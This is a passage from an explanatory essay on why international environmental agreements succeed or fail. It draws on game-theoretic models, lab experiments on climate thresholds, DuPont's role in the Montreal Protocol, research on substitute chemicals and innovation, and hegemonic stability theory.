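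Joining is now a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do and stay out if they don't. The treaty can still get stuck at four members, because an outsider loses only 0.2 when the group is that small. A minimum-participation clause is much more useful with the trade restrictions than without them. If the treaty takes effect only when 51 countries have ratified it, a country can ratify without the risk of paying for abatement while most others stay out.

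Joint commitment probably matters for whether an agreement enforces itself. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) show in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* that if states decide individually whether to make trade conditional on the supply of a public good, the best they can hope for is a coordination game with an unreliable outcome.

The Montreal Protocol used both devices. It took effect only after at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of ozone-depleting substances, had ratified it. It also banned members from trading these substances, or products containing them, with non-members. The negotiators had planned to extend the ban to products made with the substances but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but experts judged this unworkable and the parties never adopted it.

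Members might not carry out such a ban, because they would lose trade too. If each member in the example also lost 0.05 for every outsider, it would take 75 members instead of 51 to make joining worthwhile. Barrett argues that a threat must be both severe and credible, and that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe.

He thinks the Montreal trade ban was credible because of leakage, the shift of production to countries outside a treaty. If members had closed their CFC factories but kept buying from non-members, they would have lost business to foreign competitors without protecting the ozone layer, so banning those imports was in their own interest. Leakage makes it harder for a few states to act alone, but it can give a large coalition a reason to punish states that stay out.

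The parties never had to impose the ban, according to Barrett's 2008 article. We would expect that if the threat worked, but it also makes the threat's effect hard to measure. The Multilateral Fund gave developing countries another reason to join by paying their costs, and some producers may have planned to cut back anyway. Barrett regards the payments as part of the same design, since threatening poor countries with sanctions would have been unfair if joining had left them worse off.

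The trade threat seems to have helped with compliance too. When Russia was about to miss its obligations, the other parties implicitly threatened to restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked. He argues more generally that a punishment large enough to keep a state in a treaty is also large enough to make it comply, because the worst a member can do is behave as though it had never joined.

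Kyoto had nothing comparable. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tons in the first period had to cut an extra 130 tons in the next, but it could insist on a generous new limit before agreeing to that period, or miss the target again. Barrett argues that the offender would have to punish itself. By 2005, Canada's emissions were about 30 percentage points above its target, and in 2011 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

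Copying the Montreal ban for climate would be difficult, because making almost anything releases greenhouse gases. Two identical products could have very different emissions, so customs officers would have to know how each factory got its electricity. A cruder tariff on all goods from non-members avoids this problem, but Barrett warns that countries might see it as illegitimate and retaliate. William Nordhaus modeled a "climate club" with such a tariff in 2015. According to *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2018), his results show that the tariff could bring full, partial or no cooperation, depending on its size and the damage done by a ton of carbon.

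In 2008, Barrett proposed dividing up the climate problem and enforcing each part by whatever means suited it. He suggested that a separate treaty modeled on the Montreal Protocol could control HFCs and two other kinds of industrial gas better than Kyoto did. In 2016, governments brought HFCs under the Montreal Protocol itself through the Kigali Amendment. There is still no equivalent agreement for carbon dioxide, which causes most of the warming.

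### Known and unknown thresholds

In all these examples, each cut brings the same small benefit. Some dangers instead have a threshold beyond which the damage is suddenly much worse. Barrett's 2013 article shows that if states know where the threshold is, and avoiding it costs little compared with the damage, they may not need penalties. Once the others have done their share, each state prefers to do its own, because holding back would cause a catastrophe that it would suffer too. The states then only need to agree on who does what, and treaties are a good way to settle that.

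Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten and were not told that the game was about climate change. The experimenters gave each player €11 to buy chips, up to ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Each player also had €20 that could not be spent on chips. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, but if the group contributed too few, every player lost a large sum. Before deciding, the players each proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding.

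Ten groups played each of four versions.

| Loss per player | Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15 | 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| €10–20 | 150 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| €15 | 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| €10–20 | 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Where the table gives a range, a computerized wheel picked the number after everyone had contributed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation. In 16 of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, members contributed so little that the loss was certain before the wheel turned. The other four groups had at least an 80 percent chance of the loss, and all four suffered it.

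The incentives explain most of this. If 150 chips are needed and the other nine players give 15 each, the tenth can either give 15 for €6 or lose €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each expensive chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains 15 cents from the lower risk and the 5 cents that every chip pays each player, but the chip costs €1. The ten players together gain €2, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

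When players knew the threshold, 98 percent contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When the threshold was unknown and the loss was fixed, 82 percent contributed less than they had pledged, although they had proposed higher group targets. The two failures with a known threshold each happened because one player gave much less than promised, so even then success depended on every player.

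Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how much uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation fail. Holding back one expensive chip saves a player €0.95, net of the lost €0.05, but raises the risk of losing €15. The narrower the range of possible thresholds, the more each missing chip raises that risk. The saving equals the added expected loss when the range is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips wide, so cooperation should be possible only if the range is narrower than that.

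| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss, while all ten groups in the 140–160 version were certain to suffer it. The article reports 500 participants, but the first and last rows match the 2012 results and appear to be the same games. The new evidence therefore comes from the three rows in between, which fit the prediction well.

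Students playing for a few euros are an imperfect guide to governments, which differ in what they would lose and what they can afford, and so have more to argue about. But governments can easily talk to each other, and an earlier experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues suggests that this matters a good deal. In each group, six players with €40 each had to contribute a total of €120 over ten rounds or face a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they had left. Only five of ten groups succeeded, even though they all knew the threshold. Barrett thinks the other five almost surely failed because the players could not talk to each other.

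The range of possible thresholds for climate change is wide. One well-known estimate put the concentration of carbon dioxide that would endanger the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million. In the Copenhagen Accord, governments set a limit of 2°C and then pledged cuts too small to meet it, much as the students proposed more than they gave. Even an uncertain threshold may be better than none. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players who face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than players who face none, though often not enough to avoid crossing it.

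### Free riding or conflict at home

The models in this literature treat each country as a single player, and Finus acknowledges that almost all of them ignore domestic politics. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) argue that climate policy depends mainly on distributive conflict, the struggle within each country between those who would gain from the policy and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers.

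They reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with political elites. If free riding were the main obstacle, they argued, governments would make their policies depend on what other countries did, and would do little until a treaty dealt with free riders. They found that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what others did and whether or not such a treaty existed. They added that much of the evidence cited for free riding would look the same if domestic conflict were the real cause.

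Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that the standard models make neither of these predictions, so the tests are not evidence for or against those models. Each of the FAO's ten states, for example, cuts 40 units when acting alone, whatever the other nine do and without any treaty. This is still free riding, because 40 units is a tenth of what would be best for all ten. Aklin and Mildenberger maintained their position in their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023).

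Kennard and Schnakenberg seem right about the logic, but their defense makes the theory harder to test. If a government can act alone and still be free riding, researchers who want to detect free riding have to show that it did less than it would have done if it had counted the benefits to everyone else, which is another counterfactual nobody can observe.

Some models predict that a state will do less when others do more, because each further cut is worth less than the one before. This prediction is easier to check. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) found the opposite in data on the climate laws of about 200 countries from 1990 to 2024. A country tends to pass more laws in the year after others have passed more. The strictness of policies rose together in the same way across two smaller groups of 40 and 50 countries.

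Free riding remains in Melnick's model, but governments also learn from each other's policies whether a green economy is likely to pay, and this can outweigh the temptation to do less. He presents the correlations as only suggestive. A fall in the price of solar panels, for example, could lead many governments to act at about the same time without copying each other.

Research on conditional offers also fits poorly with the free-riding view. If each state fears that others will free ride, an offer to cut emissions if others do the same should be attractive. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon tax on the condition that other rich countries adopt one, and they refused. European negotiators went to Kyoto offering to cut emissions by 15 percent if other rich countries did the same, but left with a target of 8 percent. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine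 and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments covering ten major emitters, in which only unconditional pledges by one government raised public support for ambitious policy in other countries. However, public opinion is not the same as government policy, and a conditional offer with no penalty is a weak test of what enforcement could do.

The two explanations overlap more than the articles' titles suggest. Conflict at home may determine how politically damaging a cut is for a government, which is *c* in the model, while the temptation to free ride depends on how *c* compares with the benefit. Penalties from abroad can also work through domestic politics. In 2002, the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel that the World Trade Organization ruled illegal. The European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida,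 a swing state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

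## Concentrated industries and available substitutes

The firms that make a harmful product are usually a treaty's strongest domestic opponents. They may support the treaty if they expect to profit from selling a replacement, and several scholars think this made the Montreal Protocol possible.

It also helps if only a few firms make the product. A handful of firms can agree on a position more easily than thousands can, and governments have fewer factories to watch. Governments depend on producers to tell them what is technically possible. Once a leading firm admits it could manage without the product, its competitors find it hard to keep saying that nobody can.

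### Who gains and who pays

*Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (Oye and Maxwell, 1994) distinguished two kinds of regulation and named each after an economist. George Stigler had argued that industries often want regulation because it protects them from competition. In a "Stiglerian" situation, the regulated firms gain a lot from a rule, while many other people each pay a little for it. The firms lobby to keep the rule and nobody loses enough to fight it, so it tends to last.

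Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. In an "Olsonian" situation, a few firms bear the cost of a rule while its benefits are spread thinly across the public. The firms oppose the rule harder than the public defends it, so such rules tend not to last.

Suppose a company sells 100,000 metric tons of a CFC a year at $1.50 a kilogram and makes a profit of 5 percent, or $7.5 million. Governments then ban the CFC. Half the customers find a way to do without it, and the rest buy a substitute from the same company at $7.50 a kilogram, on which it makes a 10 percent profit. Its profit rises to $37.5 million. The remaining customers together pay $300 million more than before, but this adds only $1.20 to the cost of a refrigerator that needs 200 grams. The company therefore has a good reason to lobby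 for the ban, and hardly any refrigerator buyer has a reason to lobby against it.

These numbers are illustrative, but the prices are realistic. CFCs sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram in the late 1980s, and experts working for the EPA in 1987 expected the chemical substitutes to cost three to five times as much to make (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

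The company in the example can't get this profit without the ban. As long as anyone can buy the CFC for $1.50, few customers will pay $7.50 for something that does the same job. A ban in one country isn't enough, because foreign competitors would go on selling the CFC everywhere else. The company therefore has a selfish reason to want a treaty that binds its competitors too.

In an earlier conference paper, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests*, Oye and Maxwell (1993) compared such a rule to a cartel. Consumers and would-be competitors pay for it, but the environment benefits. For Olsonian situations, they suggested giving the powerful losers a similar reason to support the rule by paying them off. The Multilateral Fund does this for developing countries.

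The theory risks the same circular reasoning as the one about vulnerability. If a rule lasts, it is easy to find somebody who gained from it and say the case fits Stigler's theory. A fair test requires evidence of what the firms expected before the outcome was clear, and there is quite a lot of it for DuPont.

### DuPont changes its mind

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) counts fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers. There were smaller ones too, and *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that thirteen producers from around the world founded two joint programs to test alternatives soon after the treaty. DuPont was the largest producer, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. It could survive without the business, since CFCs brought in only 2 percent of its revenue in 1987. For Hoechst,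 the largest West German producer, the figure was 0.5 percent.

DuPont opposed the first attempts to regulate CFCs. In the mid-1970s it pledged to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also warned that the industries involved contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy. Meanwhile, it spent about $70 million looking for substitutes. Its scientists identified several, but all were too toxic or too expensive.

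As the United States moved away from CFC sprays, producers were left with more capacity than they could use. European firms kept making CFCs for aerosols, and by one estimate American manufacturers lost about 20 percent of the world market. For more than a decade, CFC prices rose no faster than inflation.

In the early 1980s, DuPont abandoned its research on substitutes for CFCs. The National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. Other manufacturers did the same, according to Edward Parson's history of the ozone negotiations, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw no point in continuing without the prospect of regulation, according to the report of Parson's account in *Induced Innovation and International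 Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023).

This changed after the discovery of the ozone hole. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. Steed also believed that strict American regulation was coming unless the industry acted first. In September, DuPont announced that it would support international limits.

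DuPont did not yet want to give up CFCs. The internal assessment recommended holding production at existing levels, and company officials preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years rather than the ten the EPA wanted. A Greenpeace paper, *DU PONT*, quotes a company statement that the evidence did not yet "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions." On March 15, 1988, an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont said it would phase out CFCs.

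DuPont said it had followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. That may well be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had already made the important decision in 1986, with its financial prospects in mind. By then CFCs were a cheap bulk product with thin margins. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few firms had the engineering skill to make them. Another manager, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, said that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle." Some observers have suggested that DuPont's CFC patents were about to expire, but its officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that this played no part.

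The profit motive doesn't explain the timing very well. DuPont stopped working on substitutes in the early 1980s, even though CFCs were already a poor business and it knew that substitutes would command higher prices. By 1986, governments had become more likely to act. DuPont seems to have concluded that it could not prevent regulation and then looked for the kind that would suit it best. A moderate treaty that also bound its European competitors was better for the company than a strict American law that did not.

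The Europeans had much the same long-term incentives but responded more slowly. They suspected DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, and the French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that environmentalists should look for firms that stand to gain more from a rule than their competitors, and form coalitions of "the green and the greedy."

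DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and limited some of the replacements, and many customers found alternatives that DuPont did not sell. Falkner doubts that the industry could ever have come out ahead. In his view, the industry could only delay regulation, as it did until the mid-1980s, or make the rules friendlier to business.

### What was available in 1987

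If DuPont moved because it expected regulation, regulation may have driven the development of substitutes rather than followed it. Pielke (2012), in *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion*, gives the more common account, that new technology came first and made the treaty politically possible, and he expects the same order for climate change. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the treaty had pushed industry to do things it had considered impossible two years earlier. Pielke himself quotes Karen Litfin, who called it a chicken-and-egg question, since there could be no substitutes without regulation and, in many people's minds, no regulation without the promise of substitutes.

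Much of the disagreement comes from the word "available." A substitute may be available in the sense that chemists know of a suitable molecule, that a factory can make it in bulk, that toxicologists have cleared it, or that it works in the machines people own. By 1987, different uses of CFCs had reached very different stages. (HCFCs, or hydrochlorofluorocarbons, are close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone.)

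| Use | Position in September 1987 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | Cheaper propellants widely used in the United States since the 1970s | Most of Europe on course for a 90 percent cut by the end of 1990 |
| Foam food packaging | HCFC-22 in large-scale production for other uses | US approval for food packaging in 1988 |
| Electronics cleaning | No generally accepted replacement for CFC-113 | World use of CFC-113 down by more than half between 1988 and 1992 |
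| Refrigeration and air conditioning | HFC-134a known but not in commercial production | First commercial production planned for the end of 1990 |

Aerosols fit the common story best. After the 1974 warning, the American company SC Johnson switched its sprays to hydrocarbons, and most of its competitors followed before the government banned nonessential CFC sprays in 1978. In 1987, cosmetic and household sprays still accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by ozone damage. Switching those sprays to propellants already sold in America would have achieved about two-thirds of a 50 percent cut in that use.

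But hydrocarbons, the cheap substitute, had been on the market for a decade, and most European firms had not adopted them. Some told their governments that no alternatives existed while selling CFC-free sprays in the United States. Hydrocarbons were cheaper to use but required an initial investment in new equipment, which nobody was forcing the firms to make. After the treaty, they switched within a few years. The United States, which wanted deeper cuts than the Europeans, had already made this easy cut.

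Electronics fits the common story worst. Manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113 and described it as essential. The American military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required suppliers to use CFC solvents, and chemical firms warned that CFC-113 would be the hardest CFC to replace. In January 1988, four months after the signing, the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based cleaning method that worked as well. The work had presumably begun before the signing, but few others in the industry had expected such a method. Engineers then found ways to solder circuit boards that made cleaning unnecessary.

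Refrigeration was slow to switch to substitutes for both technical and commercial reasons. Chemists had known the likely replacements for decades but still had to test their toxicity, find a way to make them cheaply and check that they worked with existing compressors and lubricants. The industry's use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 metric tons in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. In 1988, people in the industry did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993. A year later, DuPont said it would start production by the end of 1990.

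Known methods could therefore achieve much of what the original treaty required, but not the complete phase-out the parties agreed to in 1990. According to Falkner, neither producers nor users of CFCs thought a phase-out was feasible in 1987.

### Patents before and after the treaty

Dugoua tested this more systematically. She counted how many American patents and scientific articles each year mentioned 14 HCFCs and HFCs that experts had regarded as the most promising substitutes. To allow for a general rise in chemical research, she compared these counts with those for 28 hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals that have similar uses but are unrelated to the ozone layer. She chose the pollutants whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes.

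After 1987, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents and 13 more articles a year than the comparison predicted. The earlier averages were 5.4 patents and 2.2 articles a year. The increase became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, which is about as soon as could be expected.

The true increase in research was probably smaller. Adding up the 14 substitutes gives 294 extra patents a year, but a patent that mentions five of them counts five times. In a second analysis, Dugoua counted each document only once and compared the total with a weighted mix of pollutants. This gave 84 extra patents a year (an increase of about 135 percent) and 49 extra articles a year (about 177 percent). Even these smaller increases are hard to reconcile with the idea that the research was mostly finished by 1987.

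Another explanation, in line with the Europeans' suspicion of a secret breakthrough, is that firms had already developed the substitutes but kept them secret. Dugoua replies that this would have been risky, because several companies were working on the same molecules and any of them could have patented first. Once the treaty created a market, firms with finished inventions should have quickly applied for patents, but the monthly figures show only a gradual rise. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and another American producer, Allied, did apply for some patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start. But most of their patents came after 1989. Of the 566 firms that patented on the substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before.

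Patents rose sharply even for six substitutes with purely industrial uses, such as large chillers, which consumers never see. This suggests that public alarm about the ozone hole was not the only reason for the research.

It is harder to separate the treaty's effect from the effects of everything else governments did. Dugoua's estimates include the effects of the 1990 and 1992 amendments and of the national laws that followed. In 1986, before there was a treaty, DuPont also expected strict American rules and revived its research on substitutes. Some of the increase would therefore have happened anyway, and a comparison with unrelated pollutants can't show how much. The study is good evidence that limits, or the expectation of them, led firms to innovate, but weaker evidence that the limits had to be international. Still, a firm that competes worldwide would probably invest more for a world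 market than for an American one.

Dugoua calls this induced innovation and thinks it changes the theory of self-enforcing agreements, which usually treats abatement costs as fixed. A modest treaty makes firms experiment, which lowers the cost of the next cut and lets states accept a stricter treaty. On this account, the 1987 agreement mattered more for making later targets affordable than for the targets it set.

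But lower costs do not always make an agreement more stable. In the simplest model in the last section, cutting the cost of abating from 60.5 to 3.5 shrinks the stable coalition from 61 countries to 4. Free riding disappears only when the cost falls below 1, which is each country's benefit from its own abatement. A smaller reduction can help if the treaty also restricts trade with outsiders. In the earlier example, where abating cost 3.5, outsiders joined once the treaty had 51 members. If innovation reduces that cost to 2, they join once it has 21.

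### Finding out what was possible

Charles Sabel and David Victor, in *Fixing the Climate* (2022), put less weight on both the profits and the original targets. They argue that in 1987 nobody, including the firms themselves, knew how far each industry could cut back, so negotiators could not have written down the right limits. The parties set provisional targets, had specialists in each industry look for solutions, and revised the targets based on what the specialists found. Firms had a reason to take part because the alternative was a ban designed without them. Sabel and Victor call this "experimentalist" governance.

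The record of the treaty's expert panels supports much of this. In 1988, the head of the UN Environment Programme, Mostafa Tolba, set up panels to advise the parties and brought in experts from companies and armed forces that had pledged to phase the chemicals out. In 1989, the technology panel concluded that the world could cut the main CFCs by more than 95 percent by 2000. In 1991, its successor expected consumption to halve by 1992, three years ahead of the treaty's schedule. Each report made a stricter target easier to defend, and the parties tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992.

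Much of the work consisted of small practical discoveries. For example, specialists found that 90 percent of emissions of halons, the ozone-depleting chemicals used to put out fires, came from testing and training, which fire services could do without releasing halon. They also showed that water sprinklers could protect most electronic equipment. The parties then ended halon production in richer countries by 1994, two years before they ended CFC production there. In Thailand, American and Japanese electronics companies discovered that factories making goods for multinational companies, including their own, used 80 to 90 percent of the country's ozone-depleting solvents, so a pledge by these companies could deal with most of the problem.

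Andersen and colleagues took part in the events they describe and have a stake in the panels' reputation. Falkner, an outsider, agrees that technical knowledge drove the revisions but stresses that it gave companies power. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programs, so what they believed possible depended on where firms had chosen to invest.

His comparison of industries also suggests that the prospect of selling substitutes, which helps explain why CFC producers accepted a treaty, explains little of how quickly most users stopped needing CFCs. Aerosol and electronics firms gave up CFCs fastest, and the producers had little to sell them instead. Electronics companies had their own engineers and did not depend on the chemical industry, whereas refrigerator manufacturers worked closely with it and waited for its products. By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues,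 only 15 percent of the applications that once used ozone-depleting substances had switched to other fluorinated chemicals, the kind that firms like DuPont sell. The rest had moved to different technologies, stopped leaks or done without.

### When the substitute does harm too

Producers also had a reason to favor the substitutes they could sell over better ones. HCFCs still contain chlorine, but the 1987 treaty did not restrict them because they destroy less ozone than CFCs. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might prove unacceptable. DuPont and Atochem expanded production anyway, and DuPont hoped that HCFCs would meet up to 40 percent of future demand for CFCs.

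Producers that had helped to strengthen the rules on CFCs helped to weaken the rules on HCFCs, the replacements in which they had invested. When environmental groups called for an early end to HCFCs, the producers answered that nobody would invest in a product that governments might soon ban, so users would keep their CFCs for longer. This argument was self-interested but not unreasonable. In 1990, the parties set only a voluntary deadline of 2040 for HCFCs, or 2020 if possible. In 1992, they made the phase-out binding, but the United States and France secured an allowance for air conditioning in large buildings until 2030.

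A different solution for refrigerators came from outside the chemical industry. In 1992, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, DKK Scharfenstein, to build ten refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, which do not harm ozone. The main German manufacturers campaigned against the technology, then adopted it. By 1996 it had 90 percent of the German household market. Because hydrocarbons are flammable, safety rules in the United States effectively kept these refrigerators out, and manufacturers there stayed with HFCs.

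HFCs contain no chlorine, but they warm the climate. HFC-134a, which car makers chose for air conditioning, traps more than a thousand times as much heat over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2007 the parties sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, partly to protect the climate, and they later adopted the Kigali Amendment solely for that purpose. It requires richer countries to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 percent by 2045.

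DuPont also supported limits on HFCs, about twenty years after it supported limits on CFCs. By then, a new generation of chemicals, hydrofluoroolefins, was ready to replace some HFCs. This repetition is good evidence that firms back a ban when they have a replacement to sell. It also suggests that a treaty that relies on their support may have to deal with one replacement after another.

### Fossil fuels and other hard cases

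Concentration alone does not make an industry cooperative. According to a 2017 Guardian headline, 100 companies are responsible for 71 percent of global emissions, yet oil and coal producers have mostly resisted strict climate agreements. As Jehn points out in a 2026 blog post, the firms that made CFCs sold many other products, whereas fossil fuel companies have little else to sell. Solar and wind power can replace part of what these companies sell, but other companies usually sell the panels and turbines. In Oye and Maxwell's terms, the situation is Olsonian, with large losses for a few firms and benefits spread across the world.

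Phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals also disrupted users' lives less than cutting carbon emissions does. Matthew Paterson, a political scientist interviewed in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, observes that nobody worried about having to use a different hairspray. Carbon cuts affect how people travel, heat their homes and eat.

But an industry with high emissions may still support climate agreements. In *Sectors, Pollution, and Trade*, Genovese (2019) reports that Serbia's power industry, a heavy polluter, supported international rules, while an Indonesian forestry association with low emissions resisted some of them. She argues that emissions matter mainly in combination with exposure to foreign trade. A polluting firm that sells only at home can pass the cost of a rule on to its customers. Among firms that compete abroad, a polluting one may lose business and a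 clean one may gain.

To test this, Genovese analyzed 73 statements that business associations submitted to the UN climate talks between 2007 and 2014. Since businesses rarely say openly that they oppose climate cooperation, she treated vague language as a sign of reluctance and measured it with a statistical model of word patterns. In industries that traded heavily, statements became vaguer as emissions rose. Similarly, governments supported cooperation less in countries whose high-emission industries were open to trade.

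Vagueness is a rough measure of opposition, because an association may also be vague when it has no strong view. All but five of the statements came from associations based in OECD countries (mostly rich democracies), so the results may not apply to state-owned oil companies or Chinese steelmakers. The finding fits the CFC case. DuPont wanted a treaty because it was exposed to foreign competition and the treaty would bind its competitors. The climate agreements of the period set limits for rich countries only, so a polluting exporter in one of them had reason to fear competitors that faced no limits.

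The Montreal Protocol also faced the kind of concentrated opposition Olson described. Farmers used methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that destroys ozone, to sterilize soil. American growers, especially of strawberries, lobbied for exemptions and won them wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption." The exemptions delayed the phase-out by several years, although according to Jehn the gas was fairly easy to replace. The growers expected to pay for the change and had no new product to sell.

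### What a substitute has to provide

A usable substitute has to give existing users most of the same service at a cost they will accept. Its price may matter less than its share of the final bill. A coolant that costs five times as much hardly affects the price of a refrigerator, but switching to one that doesn't work in existing equipment can be very expensive. In the early 1990s, American car makers pointed out that 140 million cars still needed CFCs for air conditioning. The government, which had been pressing for a faster phase-out, had to ask DuPont to keep making CFCs for an extra year.

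Firms that can block a treaty also need a reason to accept it, such as compensation or the chance to sell the substitute, as DuPont hoped to. If the profits go to other firms, as they often do when solar power replaces coal, a good substitute may make existing producers fight the treaty harder. Those producers may still lose if their customers stop buying from them, as happened in electronics, so producers' consent is most valuable where customers cannot solve the problem themselves.

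At the 1990 negotiations in London, developing countries, which lacked advanced chemical industries, wanted access to the new technology as well as money. Without the technology, they would have to give up a chemical they could make and buy a substitute that only a few Western firms could produce. The richer parties promised to help them obtain the technology but refused to make companies license it.

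A treaty can work even if no substitute is ready when states sign it. In 1987 it was enough that the leading firms believed they could develop one within about five years and that the treaty made trying worthwhile. This worked partly because chemists and engineers could find other ways to do what CFCs did. Refrigerator owners want cold food, and they lose nothing if their neighbors have it too. When buyers want an advantage over a rival, as governments often do with weapons, a substitute that serves both sides equally well may be worth little to either.

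## Leadership by a dominant state

Someone has to propose a treaty, put pressure on governments that resist it and find money for those that can't afford it. According to hegemonic stability theory, this usually takes one very powerful state. Cooperation tends to fail when no such state exists, or when the one that exists isn't interested.

### Paying, and making others pay

The theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In 1973, the American economist Charles Kindleberger argued that it was so deep and long because no country stabilized the world economy. A stabilizer would have kept its market open to goods that exporters could not sell elsewhere, lent more abroad when business was bad, and supplied cash during financial panics. Britain had done this before the First World War. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*,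 report his view that in 1929 Britain was unable to play this role and the United States was unwilling.

Kindleberger treated economic stability as a public good. He reasoned, as Webb and Krasner explain in *Hegemonic stability theory* (1989), that small and medium-sized countries free ride because they know their own contributions would make little difference, and that only a very large country has enough at stake to act by itself.

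Suppose a public good costs 30 to supply, and nobody can supply just part of it. It is worth 40 to one large state and 5 to each of ten small ones. No small state would pay 30 for a benefit of 5, but the large state gains 10 even if it pays for everything. A strong enough large state can also make the small states contribute. The table shows the net benefits, using illustrative numbers.

| | Large state | Each small state | All eleven states |
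|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody supplies the good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large state pays for it all | 10 | 5 | 60 |
| Large state collects 4 from each small state | 50 | 1 | 60 |
| Large state collects 6 from each small state | 70 | −1 | 60 |

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes a "benevolent" version of the theory, in which the hegemon bears the cost of supplying a public good, from a "coercive" version, in which it makes others pay. In Snidal's example, the world gains 60 in total either way, and only the division changes. Coercion isn't necessarily exploitation, since a small state that pays 4 still does better than if nobody supplied the good. But a hegemon that can collect 4 can probably collect 6, and at 6 the small states would be better off without the hegemon.

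Kindleberger had the benevolent version in mind. According to Reich and Lebow's *Influence and Hegemony* (2017), he wrote about leadership and objected to the word "hegemony." The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner emphasized power and security more. In their version, states also care about relative gains, meaning how their gains compare with a rival's. A state may therefore refuse an arrangement that would make it richer if a dangerous rival would gain more.

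All three writers warned in the mid-1970s that American decline would make the world economy less open and less stable. When Krasner and Webb checked in 1989, trade was still growing faster than output. But American decline had also stopped. The US share of OECD output fell from about 58 percent in 1953 to 40 percent in 1970, and was still 40 percent in 1986. The forecast failed, but this was a poor test of the theory because the United States was still the hegemon.

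### Managing without a hegemon

Snidal's main objection is that the theory assumes other states cannot act together. Suppose the large state in the example declines and two of the small ones grow, until the good is worth 12 to each of the three. No one state would now pay the full 30, and no two would split it, since the good is worth only 24 to them together. But if all three pay 10, each has a net gain of 2. Each also knows that the other two would stop providing the good if it left. The same pressure holds a small coalition together in the models of self-enforcing agreements.

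Snidal thought a hegemon's decline might even leave everyone better off. This is possible because a state acting alone supplies only as much as suits itself, while a group that decides together considers the benefit to all its members. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* applies a similar idea to the G7, the group of large rich democracies, calling it a "group hegemon" that can manage economic crises if its members have suitable ways to work together.

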